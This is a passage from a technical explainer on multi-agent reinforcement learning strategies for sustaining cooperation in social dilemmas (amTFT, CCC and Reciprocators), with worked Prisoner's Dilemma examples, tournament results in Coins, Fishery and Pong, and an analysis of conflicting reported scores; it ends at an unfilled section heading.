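Lerer and Peysakhovich's Theorem 1 identifies the partner's best response to an idealised amTFT agent, one that knows both policies and their values exactly and so needs no allowance for estimation error. The theorem requires the cooperative policies to be interchangeable and the defecting policies to form an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation. Punishment must also be able to lower the partner's payoff enough to satisfy the inequality for k.

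The remaining condition, π^D-dominance, concerns a partner's best response to punishment. Suppose the agent defects for k turns and then cooperates. The game is π^D-dominant for the partner if, for every k and from every state, the partner can do no better than to defect for those k turns too and then cooperate.

Under these conditions, the partner's best response is to follow the cooperative policy while the agent cooperates and the defecting policy while the agent punishes. Since amTFT starts by cooperating, a partner that responds this way never triggers punishment, and the two cooperate throughout.

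The proof uses the fact that once player 1's rule is known, player 2 faces a single-agent decision problem. Its state includes whether player 1 is punishing and for how many more turns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the same point about tit-for-tat, where the problem has only two states. In a discounted problem like this, a plan is optimal if no single departure from it increases the total payoff. If player 2 departs while player 1 is cooperating, player 2 gains d and then loses more than αd. If player 2 departs during a punishment, it gains nothing, because of π^D-dominance. The punishment comes a turn later than the gain, so with a discount factor δ it is safe to set α to at least 1/δ, which is about 1.11 when δ is 0.9.

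π^D-dominance is a demanding condition. The agent calculates the cost of its punishment on the assumption that the partner will answer with the defecting policy. If the partner can hide from the punisher, or has some profitable activity that the punisher cannot disrupt, the punishment costs it less than the agent calculated and may no longer deter it. A learned defecting policy is also only approximately an equilibrium, which gives a partner that keeps learning more room to find a better reply.

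The theorem also does not show that two amTFT agents recover from a mistake. Suppose two such agents, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each punishing a defection for one round, and B defects by accident. A punishes B in the next round. If B tracks A's debits but not its own, it records A's punishment as a defection and punishes A in turn. The two agents then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake.

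Longer punishments make this worse. Suppose each punishment lasts seven rounds and neither agent adds up debits while it is punishing. When A returns to cooperation, B still has one round of punishment left, which A records as a new defection. A round later, B returns to cooperation and records A's new punishment as a defection. Each agent ends up cooperating in only one round out of eight, always while the other defects. A threshold above 1 would have prevented this because the first accident would not have triggered a punishment.

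### CCC and its threshold

amTFT would not work in Fishery, because an agent cannot see what its partner does across the lake. It can only notice that few mature fish are arriving. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed CCC for games like this. A CCC agent tracks its own average reward per turn. It follows the cooperative policy while that average is above a threshold T, and the defecting policy otherwise.

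The threshold lies between two reward rates:

T = (1 − α) × ρ_CC + α × ρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. It is unrelated to the α in amTFT, which sets how severe the punishment is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

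### One mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a CCC agent with this threshold meets a partner that always cooperates, except that it defects once by accident, in round 5.

| Round | CCC agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Agent's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 each round | 3.00 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 2.40 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 2.67 |
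| 7 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 2.86 |
| 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 2.88 |

The accident pulls the agent's average below 2.7, so the agent defects. The partner keeps cooperating, which gives the agent 4 points a round. After two such rounds the average is back above the threshold, and the agent cooperates again in round 8. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

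Now suppose the partner is also a CCC agent with the same threshold.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | A's average so far | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects by accident | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 8 | Defects | Defects | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Agent B cooperates in round 6 because its average is still high, but the other agent's defection lowers that average so much that both agents are below the threshold afterwards. From then on, each round of mutual defection earns them 1 point and pulls their averages down further, so neither will cooperate again unless something outside the rule changes their behavior.

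Apologising also takes more rounds the later B starts. If B began to cooperate unconditionally after round 20, it would have to let A exploit it for 19 rounds before A's average exceeded 2.7.

Whether the agents get trapped depends a good deal on when the accident happens. With a threshold of 2.7, an accidental defection in any of the first five rounds leads to permanent mutual defection. If it happens in rounds 6 to 10, agent A retaliates once and both agents then return to cooperation. From round 11 onwards, A's average is high enough that A does not retaliate.

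Lowering the threshold to 2.5 helps the agents recover from an accident in round 5. Agent A still retaliates, but both averages are then 2.67, so the agents cooperate again from round 7. Accidents in the first three rounds can still prevent them from returning to cooperation.

But a more lenient agent is easier to exploit. With the threshold T at 2.7, a partner can defect in just under one round in ten without pushing the agent's average below T. The partner then averages almost 3.1 points, compared with 3 for always cooperating, and the agent averages little more than 2.7. With T at 2.4, the partner can defect in almost one round in five, so it averages close to 3.2 and the agent little more than 2.4.

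The partner can also cooperate for a long time and then defect many times in a row. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, it can defect 12 times in a row before an agent with a threshold of 2.7 responds, or 25 times before an agent with a threshold of 2.4 does.

### The two guarantees of CCC

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about long-run average rewards under CCC. The first, "Cooperation Wins", is that if the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards converge to what they would get if both always cooperated. The second, "Defecting Doesn't Pay", is that a partner whose policy holds the agent's long-run average reward below T gets no more on average than it would from mutual defection.

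CCC's main assumption is reward ergodicity, which means that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward converges with probability one to a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. A game in which an early accident can permanently lower a player's rewards does not qualify, because the player's long-run average then depends on whether the accident happened. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that CCC could extend to some games that violate this assumption. For example, if a lasting but unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor, the agent could monitor the ratio between the rewards instead of its own total.

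The theorem also assumes that the defecting policies form an equilibrium in which both players score less than they would if both cooperated. It further assumes that, against a cooperator, an agent that mixes cooperation and defection does at least as well as one that always cooperates. This last assumption holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each defection against a cooperator scores 4 points instead of 3.

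The proof of the first guarantee has two steps. When the partner cooperates, the agent's average reward tends to at least ρ_CC, whatever mixture of policies the agent has followed. Since ρ_CC is above T, the agent's total reward eventually exceeds what the threshold requires by any given amount. We call this excess the agent's reserve.

The second step shows that a large enough reserve lasts. If both players cooperate from some point on, ergodicity implies that the agent's average reward since that point will almost certainly stay above T after some number of turns. Rewards have a lower bound, so the agent can lose only a limited amount before then. Once its reserve covers that amount, the agent almost certainly never falls below the threshold again. It therefore defects only a finite number of times, which doesn't affect its long-run average.

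The second guarantee is easier to prove. If the agent's average settles below T, then from some turn on the agent always follows the defecting policy. Because the defecting policies form an equilibrium, the partner can't earn more than the mutual-defection rate against that policy.

The first guarantee covers the partner in the first table, whose single accident makes no difference in the long run. It does not cover the second table, because agent B is following CCC instead of the cooperative policy, and so defects once its own average is too low. The second guarantee does hold there, but it is little comfort, since it only limits B to 1 point a round while A gets 1 point too. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to two principals who have both chosen CCC and whose agents occasionally make mistakes.

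Neither guarantee rules out a partner that defects in almost one round in ten, because defecting at that rate keeps the agent's average reward above the threshold T. A partner does better by cooperating than by defecting enough to push that average below T, but cooperation is not always the best reply to CCC.

A CCC agent is guaranteed at least the payoff rate of mutual defection in the long run if its partner eventually learns a best response to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't hold against a partner that wants to harm the agent even when doing so lowers its own payoff.

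The assumption about mixing is also strict, because switching often between policies can lower an agent's payoff. Suppose an agent cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right. If it keeps switching, it will stay in the middle and earn nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore give the agent two thresholds, a lower one at which it starts to defect and a higher one at which it returns to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these might be 2.4 and 2.7. The gap between them in total points grows as the game goes on, so the agent has to stay with each policy for longer and only needs to do well when it switches rarely. They think the single threshold probably works in practice in games such as Coins, even though the strict assumption does not hold there.

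### Thresholds for games that end

Comparing rewards with a fixed average can mislead an agent early in a game. In the first hundred steps of Fishery, an agent may have caught few fish because its partner is greedy or because few have appeared. Peysakhovich and Lerer list three reasons why an agent can earn less than expected even when both players cooperate: the partner's version of the cooperative policy may differ from the agent's, the starting position may be unfavourable, and the rewards may be random.

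Their practical version of CCC therefore replaces the fixed threshold with one that changes at every step. The agent simulates a batch of games in which both players cooperate and another in which it cooperates while its partner defects. At step t, it takes a low percentile of its total reward across the cooperative games, and its mean total reward across the games in which the partner exploits it. The threshold is

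T(t) = (1 − α) × (low percentile with a cooperator) + α × (mean with a defector).

The agent cooperates if its actual total so far is at least the threshold. For example, suppose that by step 200 the 10th percentile of the cooperative games is 80 points and the mean of the exploited games is 20. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 points. About a tenth of cooperative games would be below 80 at that step, but fewer would be below 77.

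In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and an α of 0.05. In their example, the cooperative games stayed mostly above the threshold and the exploited games mostly fell below it, even after a short time. A lower percentile or a higher α means fewer false accusations but more missed defections, and no setting removes both errors when cooperative and exploited games overlap. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, repeated games become harder once monitoring is imperfect in this way, because a noisy signal cannot identify every deviation with certainty.

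### Observation, cost and speed

The main difference between the two strategies is that amTFT reacts to what the partner can expect to gain from an action, while CCC reacts to the reward the agent itself has received.

| | amTFT | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must observe | The state of the game and the partner's actions | Enough to follow its own policies, plus its own reward |
| When it needs the partner's rewards | In training and during play | In training |
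| What it computes during play | Rollouts, or the output of a learned value function | A comparison of its total reward with a threshold |
| When it detects a defection | When the estimated gains exceed a threshold | When its own losses have added up |

amTFT is considerably more expensive to run. Suppose an agent checks a suspicious move with 32 simulated games for each of the two actions, and each simulated game lasts 100 steps. That single check takes 6,400 simulated steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer's CCC agents also used 32 simulated games of each kind, but they advanced each game by one step for every step of the real game, which comes to 64 simulated steps a turn. A designer can even compute all the thresholds beforehand and reuse them in every game.

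The tradeoff is that CCC responds to defection more slowly, especially when losses are rare and large. Peysakhovich and Lerer show this with two versions of the video game Pong. In the ordinary version, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. In the risky version, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is still 2 points, but a player who is scored on ten times has about a 35% chance of losing nothing, and a CCC agent has nothing to respond to until a loss occurs. In games of 1,000 steps, defectors could exploit it. amTFT behaved much as it did in the ordinary version because it uses expected rewards, although it would need larger batches of rollouts to estimate them.

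Judging by results can also be unfair to an unlucky partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides a sum of money by choosing one of two dice to roll. The first die usually produces an even split and the second an uneven one. If the person chooses the first die and it gives an uneven split, a CCC agent receiving the money would count this as a defection, while an agent that judges intentions would look at which die the person chose. In experiments, people also respond strongly to the outcome, even when they can see the choice.

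amTFT has a gap of its own. Since the debit measures what the partner gains, a partner that harms the agent without gaining anything runs up no debit, and amTFT keeps cooperating with it. A CCC agent would at least notice the loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine both kinds of evidence.

### When there is more than one way to cooperate

Both strategies assume that cooperative policies are interchangeable. If two training runs each produce a cooperative pair of policies, player 1's policy from one run and player 2's policy from the other must also form a cooperative pair. An agent can then cooperate with a partner from another training run without knowing which cooperative policy that partner learned.

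This is plausible in Coins, where two players who each collect only their own colour should be able to cooperate even if they prefer different routes. amTFT tolerates such differences fairly well because it compares the value of the partner's action with the value of the expected one. A different route that is worth the same to the partner produces no debit.

The assumption fails when cooperation depends on a convention. Two drivers who keep meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Both conventions are cooperative, but if the drivers follow different ones, a CCC agent would lose reward and start to defect against a partner that was trying to cooperate. An amTFT agent would keep following its own convention and crashing, because its partner gains nothing from the crash and so there is no debit. Peysakhovich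 and Lerer say that such games add a coordination problem to the cooperation problem, and that communication might solve it, but they leave this to future work.

Their experiments give some evidence that cooperative policies are interchangeable in the games they chose. In their tournaments, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators that they had never trained with. But the same designers made all the agents in a game, using the same training method and definition of cooperation. Two principals who train their agents independently may not agree on that definition. Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT can then punish a partner for following a different but equally impartial standard.

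## Tournaments against fixed partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested both strategies in tournaments against partners that had finished training. As in Axelrod's tournaments, no player learned from one game to the next, so each result is the payoff that one fixed strategy earns against another. They also entered the cooperative policy as a separate strategy, and its scores are the payoffs a principal would get by training an agent on team reward and deploying it unchanged.

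### The three scores

A strategy can succeed in a social dilemma in more than one sense. In their overview of the field, *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) propose a way to measure success. The tournaments use three scores. Let S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y) be the total rewards that players 1 and 2 can expect when player 1 uses strategy X and player 2 uses strategy Y. C is the cooperative policy and D is the defecting one.

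SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. It is the only one of the three metrics that uses the partner's payoff. Its values over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section are as follows.

| Strategy | Partner's total if it cooperates | Partner's total if it defects | IncentC |
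|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 400 | −100 |
| Always defect | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 103 | 197 |

A partner gains a point a round by defecting against either unconditional strategy, because neither reacts to what the partner does. If it keeps defecting against tit-for-tat, it gains one point in the first round and loses two in every round after that.

A strategy can do well on SelfMatch and Safety and still be a bad partner. For example, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everyone else would have a SelfMatch near 300 and a Safety near zero, but its IncentC would be about −100, because another principal's agent would get nothing for cooperating with it.

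### Games and partners

Training results depend partly on chance, so the researchers repeated the training many times. They trained 100 replicates in Coins, 18 in the Pong Player's Dilemma (their name for the ordinary version of Pong in the previous section), and 50 pairs in Fishery. In the amTFT tournament, each pairing of strategies played 1,000 games. This averages out the luck of individual games, but 1,000 games between policies from 18 training runs give little information about how another run would turn out.

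The agent had not encountered its partners in the CCC tournaments before, but they came from the same training procedure and never adapted. IncentC compares only a partner that always follows the cooperative policy with one that always follows the defecting policy. The tournaments did not include a partner that steals but stays just below amTFT's threshold, so a positive IncentC does not show that cooperation is the partner's best reply.

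All the games had two players, which makes punishment simple. In a larger group, an agent that switches to the defecting policy would also hurt the players who had cooperated with it.

### Team reward and amTFT in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich report these scores for Coins:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
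| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The payoffs between the two policies follow from the first two rows. Two cooperators earn 68 points each, and two defectors earn 2 each. A cooperator that meets a defector earns −56, which is 58 points less than it would earn by defecting. The defector earns 109, which is 41 points more than it would earn by cooperating.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
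|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 68, 68 | −56, 109 |
| Player defects | 109, −56 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each move is a whole policy. The payoffs fit a count of coins. Suppose 68 coins of each colour appear in a game and the players collect all of them. A defector that takes all its own coins and 41 of its partner's gets 109 points. Each theft leaves the partner 3 points worse off, because it misses a coin worth 1 and loses another 2, so the partner ends up with 68 − 123 = −55. That is within rounding of the −56 in the table. An agent trained on team reward therefore lost about 60% of its coins to a defector without responding.

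Two amTFT agents earned 63 points each, about 7% less than two cooperative policies. A pair would lose this much by spending about one-thirteenth of the game in mutual defection, so occasional false alarms are the likely cause. But amTFT lost 16 points to a defector, compared with 58 for a cooperative policy.

amTFT is the better choice only if the agent meets defectors often enough. Suppose every partner is either a copy of the agent or a defector. The cooperative policy earns 5 points more than amTFT with a copy and 42 points less with a defector, so amTFT has the higher average once defectors make up more than 5/47 of partners, or about 11%. A company that trains both agents expects no defectors, so by using amTFT it would give up 7% of its reward for protection it doesn't need.

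The change in the partner's incentives is larger still. A partner gains 41 points by defecting against the cooperative policy and loses 33 by defecting against amTFT. If amTFT punished immediately and for the rest of the game, a defector would earn about 2 points and a cooperator 68, for an IncentC of 66. Its actual IncentC is half that, probably because amTFT returns to cooperation after each punishment and gives the defector another chance to steal.

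A partner that cooperates with amTFT presumably earns between 63 and 68 points, so a defector still earns 30 to 35. If the number of coins is the same as before, these payoffs imply that the defector takes about 35 of the agent's coins and the agent takes about 24 of the defector's. Against the same partner, an agent that always cooperated would have lost 41 coins and one that always defected 33. So amTFT loses nearly as many coins as the cooperative policy, and more than half of its improvement over that policy comes from the coins it takes in return. The defector in this tournament could not learn from being punished, so the experiment measured how well amTFT limits the damage from a partner it cannot deter.

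### Why grim trigger fails

The grim trigger agent cooperates until its partner takes a different action from the cooperative policy's, and follows the defecting policy from then on. This works very well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where grim trigger gets the same three scores as tit-for-tat over 100 rounds without mistakes.

In Coins, grim trigger's scores were almost identical to those of the defecting policy. It earned 109 points against a cooperator, exactly as many as a defector did, so it must have started defecting almost as soon as the game began.

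Grim trigger can treat a cooperative partner as a defector because it checks the partner's actions and not what those actions are worth. Suppose the partner is the red player and a red coin is two squares up and two to the right. All six of the shortest routes to the coin take four steps and are cooperative. If the agent's copy of the cooperative policy would have gone up first and the partner goes right, grim trigger records a defection, while amTFT would record no debit.

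Even a small rate of harmless disagreement is enough to end cooperation. If the partner's move differs from the expected one in 5% of steps, the chance that grim trigger has stopped cooperating reaches one half by step 14. At 1%, it reaches one half by step 69, and the chance of getting through 500 steps without a mismatch is below 1%. Two policies from different training runs will rarely agree that closely.

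Grim trigger's threat deters a partner only if the partner can avoid setting it off. In Coins, a partner that cooperated with a grim trigger agent earned 59 points less than one that defected from the start, because the cooperating partner kept collecting only its own coins while the grim trigger agent took everything.

However, the experiment doesn't separate two differences between grim trigger and amTFT. Grim trigger compares actions instead of values, and it never forgives. An agent that measured its partner's gains as amTFT does, but punished forever, might have sustained cooperation for much longer. An agent that matched actions but forgave would still have kept finding new offences. The results are therefore clearer evidence against matching actions than against permanent punishment.

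### CCC in Fishery

In Fishery, each agent walks around its own 5×5 half of the lake, out of its partner's sight. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained their agents over 40,000 games. Those that learned from their own reward became greedy and caught young fish as well as mature ones, while those that learned from the summed reward learned good policies.

When one fish appears on each side and the agents catch everything they try to catch, the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section (3, 1, 4 and 0). If both agents leave the young fish alone, each later catches a mature one worth 3. If both take the young fish, each gets 1. If only one takes the young fish, it gets 4, which is 1 for the young fish plus 3 for the mature fish its partner let through, and the partner gets 0.

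An agent that leaves young fish for a greedy partner therefore catches almost nothing. This makes Fishery a favourable game for a strategy that tracks the agent's own reward, because bad luck might reduce the catch by a few fish but is unlikely to stop it altogether. In 22 matchups against pure cooperators and pure defectors, CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and quickly avoided being fully exploited by the defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer then drew policies at random from the pool of 50 and had them play 1,000-step games. CCC agents also earned high payoffs when they met each other.

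This game is the clearest case for CCC, because CCC cooperated conditionally where amTFT could not run. The cooperative policy does not protect against exploitation, because it would keep letting young fish swim across to a partner that sent none back.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also ran CCC in Coins, where an agent can see everything, using a larger, 8×8 board and ten copies of each type of agent. CCC again cooperated with cooperators and avoided exploitation, and they judged it as effective there as amTFT. This judgement is about the pattern of results, because payoffs on the two boards are not directly comparable.

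### Both strategies in Pong

In the Pong Player's Dilemma, agents learned to play from the screen image over 38,000 games of random length. Agents that learned from their own reward tried hard to win every ball, while those that learned from the summed reward hit it straight back and forth so that nobody scored.

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC and amTFT in this game and in the risky version, with its rare 20-point losses.

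| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

Every goal lowers the players' combined reward by 1, so the best possible SelfMatch is zero. CCC reached it in ordinary Pong. Two amTFT agents lost 1.6 points each, which corresponds to about three goals a game in total. Two defectors lost 5.9 points each, which corresponds to about 12.

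CCC's Safety can also be translated into goals. Since a defector gets −5.9 against another defector, a Safety of −4.6 means that CCC gets −10.5 against a defector. If a partner that cooperates with CCC earns about zero, the IncentC of 3.3 means that the defector gets about −3.3. Both payoffs fit a game in which the defector scores eight goals and CCC scores six. CCC scores about as often as a defector would in its place, so its lower payoff comes from conceding roughly two extra goals, probably before its reward has fallen far enough for it to respond.

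CCC scores slightly better than amTFT in all three columns for ordinary Pong. With only 18 trained pairs, these gaps are too small to show that CCC is the better strategy, and Peysakhovich and Lerer claim only that it performs just as well. Matching amTFT is still a strong result, since CCC needs much less computation during play.

### The conflicting scores for amTFT

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already tested amTFT in Pong, also with 18 trained pairs, and measured a Safety of −1 in their main results. In the CCC paper, amTFT's Safety is −5.2. A Safety of −1 would make amTFT almost impossible to exploit in this game and clearly safer than CCC.

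Most of the gap appears to come from an inconsistency within the amTFT paper. Its appendix lists what each strategy earned against every other, although the captions for Coins and Pong are swapped. There, amTFT gets −11 against a defector, while two defectors get −7 each, so amTFT's Safety should be −4 rather than −1. Rounding could explain a difference of one point, but not three.

The CCC paper's scores put amTFT's payoff against a defector at −5.9 − 5.2 = −11.1, almost exactly the same as in the other paper. The remaining gap between the Safety scores of −4 and −5.2 comes from the baseline that Safety subtracts, which is what two defectors earn against each other. That baseline is −5.9 in the CCC paper and −7 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference, which might come from the length of the games or the policies that played. A loss of four or five points is the better supported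 figure, and it puts amTFT about level with CCC.

IncentC in Pong is harder to determine. The main results of the amTFT paper give 2.5 and the CCC paper gives 2.6, but the payoffs in the appendix give zero, which would mean that a partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting. A discrepancy of two or three points would matter little in Coins, where amTFT's IncentC is 33, but in Pong it determines whether a partner has any reason to cooperate. The evidence that amTFT rewards cooperation is therefore much weaker in Pong.

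### Rare, large losses

For risky Pong, Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the policies they had trained in the ordinary game, so the players moved as before and only the timing and size of the losses changed. The games lasted 1,000 steps.

amTFT still resisted defectors and still gave its partner a reason to cooperate. Its Safety even improved, from −5.2 to −3.1, but its SelfMatch fell from −1.6 to −3.6. In expected terms, two defectors still lose 5.9 points each in this version, so a pair of amTFT agents kept only about 40% of what cooperation was worth. An agent that punishes more readily would produce this pattern, since it would be harder to exploit and would more often punish a partner that had done nothing wrong. The noisier rollouts in this version could make amTFT behave like this.

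Chance may also have affected the measured scores. For a player who concedes six goals in a game, the losses have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so even an average over many games can be off by about a point.

The change in CCC's scores is too large to be noise. Its Safety fell from −4.6 to −12.2 and its IncentC from 3.3 to −5.7, so a partner now did better by defecting. Converted to goals as before, these scores correspond to about ten goals for the defector and about two for the agent, which hardly retaliated.

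The first loss takes ten goals on average, about as many as the defector scored in the whole game. In many games CCC must have had no evidence of defection until near the end, or none at all. The first evidence was a loss of 20 points, more than three times what a defector loses to another defector over an entire game.

A stricter threshold would not help, because until the first loss the agent's reward is no lower than it would be with a cooperative partner. A longer game would help, because in 10,000 steps the first loss would typically come about a tenth of the way through. It would still lower the agent's reward by 20 points, but CCC could retaliate for the rest of the game.

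## Experiments in which the partner keeps learning

Every partner in the tournaments had finished training. A partner that keeps learning is a harder test because it tries many ways of playing and keeps those that earn it more reward. Unlike a fixed defector, it might learn that amTFT tolerates small gains below its threshold.

The learner also has to discover that defection brings punishment. When it takes a partner's coin, it gains 1 point immediately and then earns slightly less for a while, and it must connect the later loss to the theft. Discounting makes this harder. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Coins agents with a discount factor of 0.98, so a reward 50 steps away counts for only 36% of an immediate one. At that rate, the 40-step punishment for stealing a coin in the DeepMind version of the game would have to last about 80 steps to have the same effect as it would without discounting.

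### amTFT as a teacher

Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the strategy of one Coins player, the Teacher, and let the other, the Learner, train from scratch on its own reward. Learners facing a Teacher that always cooperated learned to grab every coin. Learners facing a defecting Teacher did the same, but much more slowly, because a trained defector collects coins so quickly that a beginner gets few chances. Learners facing an amTFT Teacher learned to cooperate.

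The experiment's results are learning curves, but the scores from the earlier tournament show how much the players stood to gain or lose. The table gives the Learner's payoff first and the Teacher's second.

| Teacher | Learner defects | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 109, −56 | 68, 68 |
| Defecting policy | 2, 2 | −56, 109 |
| amTFT | 32, −14 | 65, 69 |

The Learner does better by cooperating only when the Teacher uses amTFT, in which case cooperating roughly doubles the Learner's score. If each Learner ends up with its better option, the Teacher gets 69 points with amTFT, 2 with the defecting policy and −56 with the cooperative one. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that even a principal who cares only about its own agent does better with amTFT than with a greedy policy. With amTFT, both players earn more than two defectors would, although the Learner would earn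 even more against a Teacher it could exploit.

They suggest using this kind of retraining as another measure of how exploitable a strategy is. The result depends on what the learner is able to learn. The Coins agents in this work chose their moves from the current board alone, so a learner of the same kind could not count its own thefts and stop just short of amTFT's threshold, though a learner with memory might.

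Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the experiment in Pong and could not make it work. They explain that the threat of defection deters a learner there only if the learner discounts the future very little, and that their training algorithm, A3C, was unstable under that condition. The tournament scores make this plausible. Two defectors scored −7 each and two cooperators −1, so each player scores 6 points less per game under mutual defection, or about 0.006 points less per step if the game lasts 1,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they normally used in Pong, even permanent punishment would make the learner lose only about 0.6 points, less than the 1 point it gets for a goal. The discount factor would have to be above 0.994 for the punishment to outweigh the goal.

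This is a problem for both amTFT and A3C, because an agent's designer cannot control how far ahead another principal's learner looks.

### How Reciprocators keep accounts

amTFT judges its partner against a cooperative policy that it learned beforehand. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, do without such a policy. Their agents, called Reciprocators, learn at the same time as their partners and receive an extra reward for returning good or bad treatment.

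The method starts with value influence, which is how much one agent's action changes what another agent can expect to earn. The partner's influence on the Reciprocator is

VI = Q(s, a) − average of Q over the partner's possible actions.

Q(s, a) is the Reciprocator's expected total reward after the actions both players took. The average keeps the Reciprocator's action fixed and weights each of the partner's actions by how often the partner would choose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the Reciprocator always earns 3 points more in a round when its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates half the time and only the current round counts, a cooperative move has an influence of +1.5 and a defection −1.5.

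The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance with each partner:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner.

Finally, it receives an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from its own training program instead of the game:

intrinsic reward = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the partner.

Suppose both players have cooperated half the time so far. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects, so the balance falls to −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward of +4.5 if it defects and −4.5 if it cooperates. If it defects while its partner cooperates, the balance returns to zero. If the Reciprocator had defected in the first round and its partner had cooperated, the balance would have been +3 and the intrinsic reward would have favoured cooperation.

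The debit in amTFT partly inspired this balance, but amTFT adds up what the partner has gained, while a Reciprocator adds up how the partner has helped or harmed it. A Reciprocator's balance therefore counts harm that brings the partner no gain, which amTFT's debit does not.

However, the Reciprocator compares the partner's actions with the partner's usual behaviour, which need not be cooperative. If the partner cooperates in only 10% of rounds, a further defection has an influence of just −0.3, and a partner that always defects has no influence. A partner could manipulate this standard by changing its habits, so Zhou and colleagues make the standard change more slowly by estimating the average from stored games and updating it only periodically.

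### What the Reciprocators achieved

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhou and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. Two naive learners, which train on their own reward and treat the partner as part of the environment, averaged −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, they averaged −1.03 and −1.06 respectively, so the Reciprocator drew its partner into almost full cooperation. The Reciprocator scored between −1.03 and −1.06 against every type of partner in the tournament.

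These figures come from agents that could calculate their expected payoffs exactly. When the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator still taught the naive learner to cooperate, but the Reciprocator's own cooperation rose and fell. Once the naive learner cooperated reliably, its moves became predictable and their measured influence fell towards zero. The game's reward then outweighed the intrinsic reward, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. This moved the balance in the partner's favour, while the partner defected more often. Eventually the intrinsic reward brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation.

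In Coins, a naive learner trained alongside a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour, and both players had positive scores. Two Reciprocators together averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points for an earlier method, LOLA, but they take that figure from the LOLA paper instead of running LOLA themselves. In Coins, they tested Reciprocators only against naive learners and each other, so all the evidence that Reciprocators resist more sophisticated partners comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

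They acknowledge that Coins may be too easy, because the current board often shows what the players did earlier and so success does not require much memory. They also chose the weight of the intrinsic reward by hand (5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins), and a bad choice could make the agent give up too much of its own reward to influence its partner.

### Does a Reciprocator still pursue its own reward?

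A Reciprocator's training signal depends on what happens to its partner, so it is a form of reward sharing as described in the first section. Team reward gives the partner's reward a fixed positive weight, whereas a Reciprocator gives it a weight proportional to the balance. That weight is positive after good treatment, negative after bad treatment and zero when the balance is zero.

Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that two such agents are no longer playing the original dilemma. They reply that the intrinsic reward encourages an agent to influence its partner, which may lead to cooperation, but does not reward cooperation itself. This describes the formula fairly but doesn't fully answer the objection, because both agents still learn from altered rewards.

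The games against naive learners are better evidence, because the partner's reward is unchanged in them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, counting only the game's payoffs, the Reciprocator also did at least as well as a naive learner against every type of partner, so a selfish principal choosing between the two would have good reason to choose the Reciprocator. The Reciprocator's altered reward is a means of training, much as team reward is when amTFT uses it to learn a cooperative policy.

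### LOLA and the partner's next step

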